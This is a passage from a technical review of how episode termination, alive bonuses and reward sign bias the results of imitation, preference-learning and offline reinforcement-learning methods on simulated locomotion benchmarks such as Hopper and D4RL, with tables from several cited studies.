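Behavior cloning did about as well as ATAC on expert data, so imitation can explain almost all of the result there without pessimism. The theory allows for this. If the data come from a deterministic and optimal policy, the only way to stay within the data is to copy that policy, so the positive bias is infinite.

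The evidence that pessimism adds something to imitation is strongest on hopper-medium, where ATAC's robots stayed up almost twice as long as those trained by behavior cloning. On walker2d-medium, ATAC's advantage was only 5 to 9 points. The gap was large on both medium-replay datasets, but Decision Transformer also beat behavior cloning there without pessimism, so pessimism may not explain all of ATAC's advantage on those datasets.

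## Imitation and preference learners that score well without a learned reward

Some methods infer a reward from an expert's demonstrations or from people's choices between short clips. Researchers often test these methods on the same simulated robots, hiding the true reward during training and using it to score the finished policy. They take a high score as a sign that the method inferred what the designer wanted. But if episodes end when the robot falls, an agent trained on a constant positive reward can also earn a good part of that score.

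### Rewards from a discriminator

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent together with a discriminator. The discriminator looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability $D$ that they come from the expert's demonstrations and not from the agent. The agent gets more reward when $D$ is higher, so it learns to behave more like the expert, while the discriminator keeps learning to tell them apart. Researchers have used several formulas to turn $D$ into a reward:

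| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three formulas rank actions in the same order, but the first is always positive, the second is always negative and the third can be either. When the discriminator can't distinguish the agent from the expert, $D$ is 0.5 and the first formula gives 0.69 at every step, which works like an alive bonus. At a discount factor of 0.99, the return is about 69 for an agent that never falls and about 27 for one that falls after 50 steps. The second formula gives the same numbers with a minus sign, so the agent does best by falling at once.

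Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, trained Hopper with a constant reward to measure the effect of the positive sign alone. They used the first formula with $D$ fixed at 0.5 for every state and action, and no demonstrations. The agent reached a return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's. That is consistent with standing still for a whole episode, which earns 1,000 in alive bonuses. But the paper reports only the return, and a Hopper that moved at 1 m/s and fell after 500 steps would get the same.

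The agent also outperformed behavior cloning, but they had made imitation harder by keeping only every 20th step of the demonstrations. With full demonstrations, behavior cloning is competitive with GAIL. They argue more broadly that when any positive reward lets an agent perform this well, it is hard to credit the agent's performance to the reward it learned.

### When success ends the episode

A positive reward causes trouble when the expert ends the episode by finishing the task. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states. The expert moves from the first to the second and then to the goal, where the episode terminates. Suppose that the agent goes back to the first state once before it finishes:

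- The move from the first state to the second makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so an ideal discriminator gives it $D = 1/2$ and a reward of 0.69.
- The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the agent's, so it gets $D = 2/3$ and a reward of 1.10.
- The expert never goes back, so that move gets $D = 0$ and no reward.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns $0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78$. The detour returns $0.69 + 0 + 0.98 \times 0.69 + 0.97 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44$. The agent therefore earns more by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

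Kostrikov and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With the positive formula, the agent failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations. The same formula had brought Hopper to a third of the expert's return without any demonstrations.

### A learned reward for the absorbing state

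Their remedy, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), stops treating the reward after termination as zero. The program adds one more number to the state, which is 0 during the episode and 1 after it terminates. The discriminator can then judge the absorbing state like any other state, which gives it a learned reward $r_{\text{abs}}$ per step. If the last step before termination earns $r_{\text{end}}$, the return from that step is

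$$r_{\text{end}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}}$$

If the expert never falls, the absorbing state appears only in the agent's episodes, and the discriminator learns to give it a low $D$. DAC uses the third formula, so a $D$ of 0.1 means a reward of −2.2 at every step after the fall, or about −218 in total. Staying up is then better than falling, even if each ordinary step earns a negative reward, as long as that reward is above −2.2. If the expert always ends the episode by succeeding, the absorbing state also appears in the demonstrations and gets a higher reward. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

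DAC corrects the bias caused by the reward's sign, but the agent still benefits from the termination rule. A discriminator that receives termination as an input can easily learn that the expert does not fall. The team behind `imitation`, a library of such methods, objects that the correction only lets all algorithms exploit this information equally.

### Three versions of GAIL, two signs

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two very small tasks that reveal whether an algorithm favors positive or negative rewards. The agent moves back and forth between two states, and from the second it can also move to a third, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode lasts ten steps. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the agent should continue for all ten steps. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so it should end the episode as soon as it can. Each imitation algorithm gets demonstrations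 from an optimal expert for the task.

Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded on EarlyTerm− but did worse than random on EarlyTerm+. None passed both tests, even though the demonstrations showed the right behavior each time. On a benchmark of robots that should stay upright, the first two implementations would have an advantage unrelated to how well they imitate.

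### Neutral rewards

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, recommend the third formula without DAC's extra state. They call the formula neutral because its value can be positive or negative.

Their argument assumes an ideal discriminator that gives a reward of $R$ for the expert's action. Any other action gets 0 under the positive formula and $-R$ under the neutral one. An agent one step from finishing can either finish and get $R$, or put off the end forever by alternating between a wrong action and an expert action. At a discount factor of 0.99, alternating is worth about $50R$ under the positive formula and about $-0.5R$ under the neutral one. Alternating is worth more than finishing at any discount factor above 0.618 under the positive formula, but never under the neutral one.

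In five small grid worlds, neutral rewards led to success in 91% to 100% of episodes, compared with at most 3% for the positive formula. A constant reward of $\log 0.5$, or −0.69, with no demonstrations was enough for a 100% success rate in an empty room, where reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early.

In another grid world, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red one counted as success. Agents trained with the constant reward succeeded 38% of the time, those trained with DAC 26%, and those trained with the neutral reward 97%. Jena and colleagues think DAC did poorly because it has only one absorbing state and can't distinguish good endings from bad ones. They used their own version of DAC with a different learning algorithm, which may explain some of the gap.

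Neutral rewards did much worse on walking robots. Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight formulas using GAIL with PPO, a common learning algorithm, and five expert demonstrations. In these results, a score of about 1 means that the agent matched the expert:

| Reward | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
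| $-\log(1-D)$, always positive | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| $\log D$, always negative | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.10 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$, neutral | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| $e^D$, between 1 and 2.72 | 0.56 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 1.11 |

Kostrikov and colleagues had already explained why a neutral reward can fail. Early in training the agent moves clumsily and the discriminator identifies it easily, so $D$ is close to 0 and the reward is strongly negative. The agent then learns to end the episode before it learns to walk. In HalfCheetah the agent can't end the episode, so the reward's sign makes no difference and all four formulas work.

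The last row shows that a positive reward can also fail. With $e^D$, even the least expert-like movement earns 1 per step, which Wang and Li suspect harms early learning. This may be the same problem Reda and colleagues had with an alive bonus of 5, when their walker balanced without taking a step. Wang and Li report only returns, so this comparison is a guess.

Wang and Li conclude that the bias toward survival may be less widespread than researchers had thought. But ending the episode quickly isn't the best strategy in any of the study's six tasks, so the positive formula had little chance to fail. The learning algorithm also matters, since the neutral reward did poorly with PPO and very well with TD3 on another two-legged walker.

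On Hopper, a constant positive reward is enough to reach about a third of the expert's return, and only a trained discriminator got the agent to the expert's level. An imitation method that matches the expert has therefore learned something from the demonstrations, but one that reaches a third of the expert's return may not have.

### What comparisons leave open

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced demonstrations with comparisons. They showed people two clips of a robot, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network then learned a reward $\hat r$ that predicts the choices:

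$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r_1}{\exp \sum \hat r_1 + \exp \sum \hat r_2}$$

Here $\sum \hat r_1$ and $\sum \hat r_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. If both clips have $L$ steps, adding a constant $k$ to the reward at every step multiplies every term in the fraction by $e^{kL}$, which cancels. The comparisons therefore show which movements are better than others, but not whether the reward for an ordinary step is positive or negative. If a robot's episodes can terminate, that sign can determine whether the agent balances or falls. Because the comparisons leave $k$ undetermined, Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero.

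Freire and colleagues ran an implementation of this method on the EarlyTerm tasks. The implementation compares segments of equal length, which all have the same total reward in these tasks. The network therefore learns nothing from the comparisons and keeps its random initial reward. Depending on that initial reward, some runs matched the expert and others did no better than random.

### Constant rewards on D4RL

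In offline preference learning, people compare clips from a fixed dataset, and an offline algorithm then trains on the learned reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, first checked whether the D4RL datasets were suitable for testing this. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the average reward in the dataset, and trained four offline algorithms. These are the returns for one of them, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), averaged over three seeds:

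| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 18.3 |
| hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

In the two Maze2D tasks, the agent pushes a ball through a maze to a fixed target. The recordings show the ball traveling to random places, so copying them doesn't solve either task.

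Shin and colleagues calculated the loss by subtracting the best of three uninformative results (average reward, zero reward and random policy) from the true-reward result, then dividing by the gap between the true-reward result and the worst of the three. With AWR, the loss was 0% on four of the five Hopper datasets and 1.2% on the fifth, but 87% and 86% on the two mazes. They considered a dataset suitable if the loss was at least about 20%.

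They then trained AWR on rewards learned from comparisons, which a program made by checking which clip had the higher true return. The next table rescales the results so that the random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100. The last column is for the version that asked about the clips on which several reward networks disagreed most:

| Dataset | Zero reward | Average reward | Learned reward |
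|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 10 | 106 | 87 |
| hopper-medium | 83 | 104 | 94 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 95 | 97 | 103 |
| maze2d-umaze | 10 | 13 | 94 |
| maze2d-medium | −11 | −16 | 86 |

The learned reward scores 94 on both hopper-medium and maze2d-umaze. Constant rewards score at most 13 on maze2d-umaze, so the result there is strong evidence that the method learned the preference behind the comparisons. The hopper-medium result is hardly any evidence of this, because a constant reward scores 104 on that task.

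### How a constant leaks information

On both Hopper datasets in the table, the average reward does better than zero, although neither distinguishes one step from another. Shin and colleagues explain why by working through AWR. The algorithm copies recorded actions and gives each one the weight

$$\exp\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, $V(s)$ is the estimated average return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights differ. If all rewards are zero, $R$ and $V(s)$ are both zero and every action gets a weight of 1. AWR then copies all the recorded actions equally, which is behavior cloning.

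With a positive constant reward, the longer the robot stays up, the higher the return. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and two recordings pass through the same state. If the robot falls 10 steps later in one and 50 steps later in the other, the returns are about 9.6 and 39.5. With $\beta$ set to 10, AWR gives the action from the recording with the later fall about 20 times as much weight. With a constant of −1, it would instead give the action that led to the earlier fall about 20 times as much weight.

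The AWR results for Hopper fit this well. AWR scored higher with the average reward than with zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. On hopper-random, its return rose from 29 with zero reward to 123 with the true reward and 130 with the average reward. So with a constant reward, AWR improved on behavior cloning at least as much as it did with the true reward. On HalfCheetah, where all recordings are equally long, AWR scored higher with the average reward than with zero reward on only three of the five datasets.

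The other algorithms were less consistent. CQL's return on hopper-random was 512 with the average reward and 11 with zero reward, but BCQ did better with the average reward than with zero reward on only two of the five Hopper datasets. The derivation applies only to AWR, and three seeds are few for comparisons this close.

### When the data are enough

Expert recordings were enough to make HalfCheetah run without a useful reward, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. In the clearest case, BEAR trained on the halfcheetah-expert dataset scored 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero reward. Shin and colleagues attribute such results to the algorithms staying close to the recorded actions.

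AWR also shows no loss on halfcheetah-expert, but it returned only 468 with the true reward, so it had little return to lose. On hopper-expert it returned 572 with the true reward, less than a Hopper gets for standing still. BEAR did worse than the random policy on maze2d-medium with all three rewards. A small loss therefore shows that a dataset is insensitive to the reward only if the algorithm did well with the true reward.

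A similar caution applies to halfcheetah-random, which Shin and colleagues selected as suitable because AWR's loss was 20%. AWR's return was 11 with the true reward and just under −48 with zero reward, while a HalfCheetah that doesn't move gets 0. CQL's returns, 3,141 with the true reward and −159 with zero reward, support the choice much better.

### Hiding the ending and changing the data

Christiano and colleagues modified their robot tasks so that the environment would not reveal information about the task. They explain, in a passage the imitation team quotes, that without variable-length episodes, human feedback is the agent's "only guidance about what it ought to do." Fixed-length episodes also make the undetermined constant in the learned reward harmless, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return.

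The imitation library's developers recommend fixed-length episodes for all tests of imitation and reward learning. A companion project, seals, provides fixed-length versions of many MuJoCo robot environments. By default, the imitation library stops with an error if someone trains GAIL or the preference method of Christiano and colleagues on episodes of varying length. Behavior cloning is exempt because it learns from single steps and can't exploit episode length.

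The team accepts some exceptions, such as a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over. Knowing that it should stay upright hardly helps it solve the cube, but researchers should still disclose the termination rule. Fixed-length episodes also usually slow training, because they keep running after the agent can no longer recover.

Shin and colleagues showed what a preference learner can do without termination in a version of CartPole, where a cart balances a hinged pole. CartPole episodes normally end when the pole falls, which by itself favors balancing. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random movement, each exactly 200 steps long, and let the pole swing freely below the track. From these recordings and different sets of preferences, they trained three behaviors:

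| Behavior | Steps out of 200 in the recordings | Steps out of 200 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it counterclockwise | 72 | 190 |

The recordings were the same each time, so the differences must come from the preferences. With the usual termination rule, the pole could not have spun.

HalfCheetah shows that fixed-length episodes don't solve the problem of expert data, so offline tests also need less helpful recordings. Shin and colleagues found that random data and data from many tasks work best for this. They kept five D4RL tasks for their main tests: the two mazes, halfcheetah-random, a traffic simulation and a kitchen task. Choi and colleagues built new datasets partly because they wanted to use 500, 1,000 or more comparisons, and earlier datasets of this kind had been tested with 100 or fewer.

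Another option is to keep D4RL and compare the learned reward with zero reward, as Zhou and Biyik did. On Hopper, that baseline may be too easy to beat. In the AWR tests on hopper-random, the learned reward scored 87 and zero reward scored 10, but a positive constant scored 106.

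## Does termination make locomotion benchmarks easy?

If a constant positive reward can outscore a learned one on Hopper, the benchmark may be easier than it looks, and termination could be the reason. Two studies tested this on Gym robots by keeping the task reward but letting episodes continue after a fall, and their results conflict. No agent succeeded without termination in one study, but in the other some agents did about as well without it as with it.

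### Keeping the task reward and removing termination

Sun and colleagues trained Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid with TD3, a standard algorithm for robots with continuous torques, and with a version of TD3 that also remembers the last few steps. They removed the alive bonus during training and restored it for testing. Both algorithms learned to move forward on all three robots with termination, but on none of them without it. The paper shows these results as learning curves and gives no threshold for success, so it is hard to tell how close the failed agents came to succeeding.

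While comparing versions of the Hopper robot, Voelcker and colleagues switched off termination in Gym's version. They tested soft actor-critic (SAC) and two algorithms that also learn to predict the robot's movement, ALM and MBPO, using 30 random seeds. SAC and ALM had similar returns with and without termination, but MBPO performed poorly without it.

The alive bonus could explain much of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues dropped it because, without termination, every policy would receive the same total bonus, 1,000 on Hopper and Walker2d and 5,000 on Humanoid. This implies that their software would have given the bonus to a fallen robot too. Gymnasium now gives it only in healthy states. Voelcker and colleagues do not report which rule their Hopper used with termination off.

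The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that a Hopper falls and never gets up, and that the discount factor is 0.99. Counted from the moment of the fall, its losses depend on the training condition:

| Training condition | Alive bonuses lost | Speed reward after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Termination, bonus of 1 | 100 | None |
| Termination, no bonus | 0 | None |
| No termination, bonus only in healthy states | 100 | Whatever the robot earns on the ground |
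| No termination, bonus in every state | 0 | Whatever the robot earns on the ground |
| No termination, no bonus | 0 | Whatever the robot earns on the ground |

Sun and colleagues compared the two conditions without a bonus. If the Hopper in the other study received the bonus only in healthy states, a fall still reduced its reward by 100 even without termination. In that case, SAC and ALM had a strong incentive to stay up that the TD3 agents lacked.

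If the bonus continued after a fall, the similar returns would be harder to interpret. A Hopper could earn a return of 1,000 while lying down and add to it by crawling or rolling. *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* had already reported a Hopper that moved as fast by rolling as with a normal gait, so a high return would not show that the robot hopped.

The difference in algorithms may also have contributed. TD3 explores by adding small random noise to its actions, while SAC is rewarded for acting unpredictably and may escape a poor policy more easily. This is a guess, because neither group tested both algorithms. Voelcker and colleagues removed termination only from Hopper, so their result doesn't show what happens in Walker2d or Humanoid.

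None of this explains why MBPO struggled while ALM did not, since both learn a model of the robot's movement. MBPO trained for far fewer steps and updated its networks more often per step, so clumsy early attempts may have made up more of its data. Without termination, the robot spends most of those attempts on the ground. Separating these explanations would require running TD3 and SAC on the same Hopper under all five conditions in the table and checking how the robots moved as well as how much reward they received.

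Sun and colleagues assume that the health limits are "loose", meaning that the best policy would respect them anyway. The failures without termination also don't show whether this is true, because an agent can fail to find the best policy even if that policy keeps the robot upright. An agent that gets more reward outside the health limits than any upright agent gets inside them would be evidence against the assumption.

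### Learning to walk without the alive bonus

Sun and colleagues trained agents with termination on and no alive bonus, and the agents learned to move forward. This conflicts with a result from Reda and colleagues, whose walker learned to fall forward when they set the bonus to zero. Both groups used TD3, so the choice of algorithm can't explain the conflict.

Even without a bonus, a good gait can be the best policy. In the invented example from the first section, a robot that dives at 3 m/s and falls after 50 steps has a discounted return of about 118. Walking earns a higher return at any speed above about 1.2 m/s. But an agent that has only learned to shuffle at 0.5 m/s would earn more by diving, and may then never discover a faster walk.

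The two simulators may differ in how likely an agent is to get stuck this way. The PyBullet walker that Reda and colleagues used receives penalties for using energy, for unnecessary collisions and for approaching its joint limits. Without a bonus, clumsy early steps could easily earn negative reward, and falling would end the penalties. Gym's robots receive only small penalties for the torques they use. Sun and colleagues also subtracted 1 when an episode terminated, but that is too little to outweigh the reward from a dive.

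In their experiment on how episodes end, Reda and colleagues kept termination on and found that handling the 1,000-step time limit correctly improved results. A low score on these benchmarks can therefore come from mishandling truncation, regardless of how difficult the movement is.

### A penalty for falling and a filter on the data

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways termination helps. Termination discourages falling, because the agent receives no reward for the rest of the episode. It also keeps the training data from filling up with samples of a robot struggling on the ground.

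Termination affects the data most early in training. D4RL's random policy keeps Hopper up for 22 steps on average. At that skill level, a million steps contain about 45,000 attempts to balance if every fall ends the episode, but only 1,000 if every episode lasts 1,000 steps and the robot can't get up. Without termination, Hopper is therefore on the ground for about 98% of the data. Peng and colleagues note that the network would then use much of its capacity on states from which the robot can hardly recover. They compare this to training an image classifier on a dataset where nearly all the images belong to one class.

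Sun and colleagues put a number on this benefit in their simplified case, which also assumes that there is no way back from a forbidden state. In the worst case, the reward that an agent loses while it is still learning, compared with the best policy, is larger without termination by a factor of at least

$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|S_c|$ the number of forbidden ones. With 1,000 states, 900 of them forbidden, the factor is about 10. A robot has continuously many states, so the formula illustrates the effect without predicting its size on Hopper.

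### Flips need termination more than walking does

Peng and colleagues tested termination on a simulated humanoid that learns to imitate short recordings of human movement. At each step, it receives a reward between 0 and 1 for matching the recording. An episode normally ends when its torso, head or certain other body parts touch the ground. Without this rule, every episode runs for 20 seconds.

They also tested a second aid, which starts each episode at a random moment of the recording. A humanoid learning a backflip then sometimes begins in mid-air and can practice the landing before it has learned to jump. The table gives the final returns, where 1 is the highest possible. For these tests, the humanoid always started from the same state and episodes continued after a fall:

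| Movement | Both aids | No termination | No random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.379 | 0.730 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.355 | 0.717 |
| Spinkick | 0.848 | 0.358 | 0.858 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.974 | 0.981 |

Without termination, the returns for the flips and the spinkick fell by more than half. Peng and colleagues describe characters that fell over and mimed the movement while lying on the ground. This still earns reward, because joint angles and joint speeds account for 75% of the reward's weight, and a character can match them at least partly while lying down.

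Walking hardly suffered when termination was turned off. But its reward is far more informative here than on Gym's robots, because the recording shows how every joint should move, whereas crawling and diving can also earn a reward for speed. The random starts also continued, so each episode still began with the humanoid in mid-stride. Peng and colleagues did not test walking with both termination and random starts turned off. They ran most settings only once, although they observed consistent behavior when they repeated a run.

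Policies with similar returns can move very differently. On the backflip task, the humanoid trained without random starts scored 0.730, close to the 0.791 it reached with both random starts and early termination, but it only made a small backward hop while staying upright. The similar returns on Hopper with and without termination could also come from different movements.

No experiment cleanly separates termination's penalty for falling from its effect on the data, but some come close to removing only one of them. Farrahi and Mahmood put a fallen Hopper back on its feet and let future reward continue, so their agent still practiced mostly upright, but it learned to dive. The DeepMind Control Suite does the reverse. Its Hopper earns nothing after it falls, and it stays down for the rest of the 1,000 steps. SAC does poorly on that version, and ALM and MBPO earned no reward.

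This suggests that both effects matter, but the DeepMind version also has an extra joint and a different reward. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that the missing termination can't explain most of the gap between the two versions, because SAC and ALM did well on Gym's Hopper without termination. The newer algorithm TD-MPC2 performs strongly on the DeepMind version, so hopping without termination is possible there too.

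### The cost of seeing only upright states

Termination can also make learning harder. Sun and colleagues point out that an agent whose episodes keep ending sees only a small part of its world and may generalize badly to the rest. They tested this in a maze bordered by lava, with an easy and a hard layout. TD3 reached the goal in 2 of 10 cases on each layout. The version with a memory of recent steps, trained with termination, reached it in 10 of 10 cases on the easy layout and 8 of 10 on the hard one. They attribute the improvement to better generalization, because the agent's current position is enough to choose a direction without memory. The version with memory also learned faster than ordinary TD3 on all three walking robots.

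The starting position narrows the agent's experience further, because PyBullet's robots begin every episode in nearly the same pose. Reda and colleagues trained a walker from this default pose and then tested it from random poses. Its return was 2,459 from the default pose, 644 when the starting joint angles were drawn from 30% of each joint's range, and 10 when they were drawn from the full range. A walker trained on the full range reached 585 in the full-range test, so some of the harder starts were recoverable.

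The default task is to keep going from a good starting position. Termination makes the benchmark easier in one respect, because a robot that falls is reset and the agent never has to learn how to get up.

### What "easy" can mean

People who call a locomotion benchmark easy may mean that a robot can earn much of the score just by surviving, that a simple controller is enough, or that agents trained on wrong rewards still do well. Each claim needs different evidence and involves termination in a different way.

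How much reward a robot gets for surviving depends on the alive bonus and the scoring scale. A motionless robot scores about 31 on Hopper, over 90 on Humanoid and 2 on HalfCheetah. It would still score about 31 on Hopper if episodes never terminated. If the designers kept termination but removed the bonus, it would get no reward for standing. The experiment by Sun and colleagues shows that agents can learn to move forward with termination and no bonus.

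For simple controllers, the clearest evidence comes from *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2024), in which Raffin and colleagues made the robots walk without using any sensors. Each joint $i$ follows a wave:

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the target angle, and $a_i$, $\varphi_i$ and $b_i$ set the size, timing and center of the swing. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed for half of the cycle and at another for the rest. A basic motor controller turns the target angles into torques. Hopper's three joints require about a dozen adjustable parameters, while the policy networks that Reda and colleagues trained have more than 65,000 in a single layer.

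Raffin and colleagues report respectable returns on five locomotion tasks, including Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, although their controller does not match the best learning algorithms on every robot. The controller uses no sensors, so it can't react to a stumble. Its returns suggest that flat ground, a fixed starting pose and the absence of pushes leave little need for feedback. The linear policies of Mania and colleagues, which use sensors, support a similar conclusion for Humanoid.

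The oscillating controller also has the repeated cycle of walking built in, which a learning algorithm has to discover. When Reda and colleagues gave TD3 the current phase of the gait as an input, Hopper learned faster but ended with a similar return, and HalfCheetah did not improve. Building the cycle into the controller removes most of the search, but an agent that only receives the phase still has to learn how to use it.

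### Good results with wrong rewards do not mean the task is easy

An agent trained offline on wrong rewards can do well even on a benchmark that is not easy in either of the other ways. HalfCheetah gives no reward for survival, yet in experiments by Li and colleagues, agents trained on its expert recordings with zero, random or reversed rewards scored above 92.

Such results also don't imply that a simple controller would be enough. An agent trained on recordings of a perfect expert can match the expert by copying, however complicated the task is. Recordings of perfect chess play would pass the test too, although no known simple rule produces perfect chess. In a less extreme case, a robot arm trained on wrong rewards inserted a peg in 83% to 92% of test episodes, although a fixed rhythm of joint movements seems unlikely to work for that task.

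The results also change with the data, even when the robot and its termination rule stay the same. On hopper-medium-replay, the algorithm PSPI scored 101 with the true reward and 31 with the reversed one. On hopper-medium, the algorithm ATAC scored over 90 with every wrong reward. Hopping is equally difficult in both datasets, so good results with wrong rewards measure how much the data and the algorithm contribute without help from the reward, not how difficult hopping is.

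A dataset that is a poor test of a learned reward can therefore still be a useful test of something else, such as whether an algorithm can build a long run out of short recordings. Replacing Hopper with a harder robot would also not fix the problem if the new recordings came mostly from experts.

### Wrong rewards as a routine baseline

The wrong-reward baseline that Li and colleagues recommend matters most for papers that claim to have learned a good reward. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a score of 90 comes from the learned reward or would have appeared anyway.

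A zero-reward baseline would take little compute. Chaudhary and Behera (2025) report in *From Novelty to Imitation* that their method takes about 20 minutes per run on one graphics processor. At that speed, running the baseline with ten seeds on each of nine locomotion datasets would take about 30 hours.

Shin and colleagues' results on hopper-random show that a learned reward can easily beat zero reward and still do worse than a constant positive reward, so both baselines are worth reporting for robots that can fall.

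The baseline agents also need the same tuning and data as the other agents. Choosing settings by the true task score, as Li and colleagues did, can make the baseline look better than it should, and removing the recorded falls can make it unstable. If an agent trained on a wrong reward fails because of its tuning or data, its low score does not show that the learned reward was good.

Practice in 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Zhou and Biyik include a zero-reward score, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* mostly uses other tasks. Chaudhary and Behera use the standard D4RL robots, and their main results include no agent trained on zero, random or constant rewards. The proposal has therefore not become a general rule, but these examples are too few to show how many researchers follow it.

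### What a baseline would add to one recent result

Chaudhary and Behera infer a reward from a single good recording. A fixed network with random weights turns each pair of successive states into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers for the good recording. On other recordings, the second network makes larger errors where the movement differs from the good one. The reward is the negative squared error, so movements similar to the good recording earn more. IQL, one of the algorithms that Li and colleagues tested, then trains on these rewards.

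Over nine locomotion datasets, the learned rewards gave a total score of 733, compared with 692 for the true rewards. Chaudhary and Behera take this as a sign that their method infers effective rewards. But ATAC also scored higher on hopper-medium with wrong rewards than with the true one, so outscoring the true reward is not enough evidence that a learned reward is effective. About two thirds of the 41-point advantage comes from the three Hopper datasets.

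Published zero-reward scores for IQL allow a rough comparison on two of the nine:

| Dataset | Zero reward (Li and colleagues) | Learned reward (Chaudhary and Behera) | True reward (Chaudhary and Behera) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.1 | 78.7 | 66.2 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 106.2 | 110.5 | 109.6 |

The learned reward seems to add about 26 points on hopper-medium but only 4 on walker2d-medium-expert, where IQL performs almost as well without any reward. The zero-reward agents trained without the recorded falls and with separately chosen settings, so these differences are approximate.

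Even the 26 points might not reflect the behavior in the good recording. The learned reward is never positive, but Chaudhary and Behera include an optional step, meant to make training more stable, that replaces it with $\alpha e^{\beta r}$, which is always positive. In data that include falls, this step would also give the agent a reason to stay up instead of a reason to end the episode. They also pick the good recording by its true return, which on hopper-medium mostly means picking a long one. Training IQL on a constant positive reward would show how much of the improvement comes from survival alone.

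### Random rewards in language models

Random rewards have also improved some language models, but through a different mechanism. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with random rewards. Its score on 500 problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the reward depended on correct answers. Models from other families often did not improve. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a rule in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update. Under random rewards, this rule tends to strengthen behaviors the model already has. One of Qwen's is reasoning in computer code, which often leads to correct answers. In this account, the improvement depends on what the model learned before this training, not on how episodes end.

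## What a termination rule specifies and what it leaves open

Ending an episode when the robot falls discourages falling but doesn't specify where the robot should go. One can read a termination rule as a partial specification of the task. It separates policies that trigger it from policies that never do, but it doesn't rank the second group. It therefore specifies more of the gait when fewer different behaviors stay within its limits.

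### Four ways for Hopper to stay healthy

Hopper's health limits allow at least four different behaviors, provided the robot stays stable. Standing keeps the torso near its starting height of 1.25 m, well above the 0.7 m minimum. Hopping in place is allowed because the default limits set no maximum height. Hopper may also travel any distance backward or forward, because the ±100 bound on other state values doesn't apply to its horizontal position, according to the Farama Foundation.

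The table compares the four over a full episode of 1,000 steps, with a speed of 1 m/s for the two that travel and control costs left out:

| Behavior | Triggers termination? | Return from the alive bonus alone | Return with the speed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | No | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hopping in place | No | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hopping backward | No | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hopping forward | No | 1,000 | 2,000 |

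Backward hopping is possible here, since the DIAYN agents of Eysenbach and colleagues learned it under termination. The termination limits rule out lying down, rolling and somersaults. An offline agent can be restricted further to the behavior covered by its data, because recordings that mostly show hopping include few ways to stand.

### Healthy states that lead to a fall

Some healthy states lead inevitably to a fall. A Hopper that leans 10 degrees and is tipping quickly may be inside every limit, yet no combination of torques will save it. The viable set is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever, which *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls the viability kernel. The designer chooses the limits, but the robot's physics determines which states inside them are viable, and the agent has to learn this.

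Massiani and colleagues asked how large a penalty for failure must be to make the best policy stay in the viable set. They assume that the robot's movements follow predictably from its actions, and that once failure is unavoidable it comes within at most $T_f$ steps. Any penalty above the following threshold is then enough:

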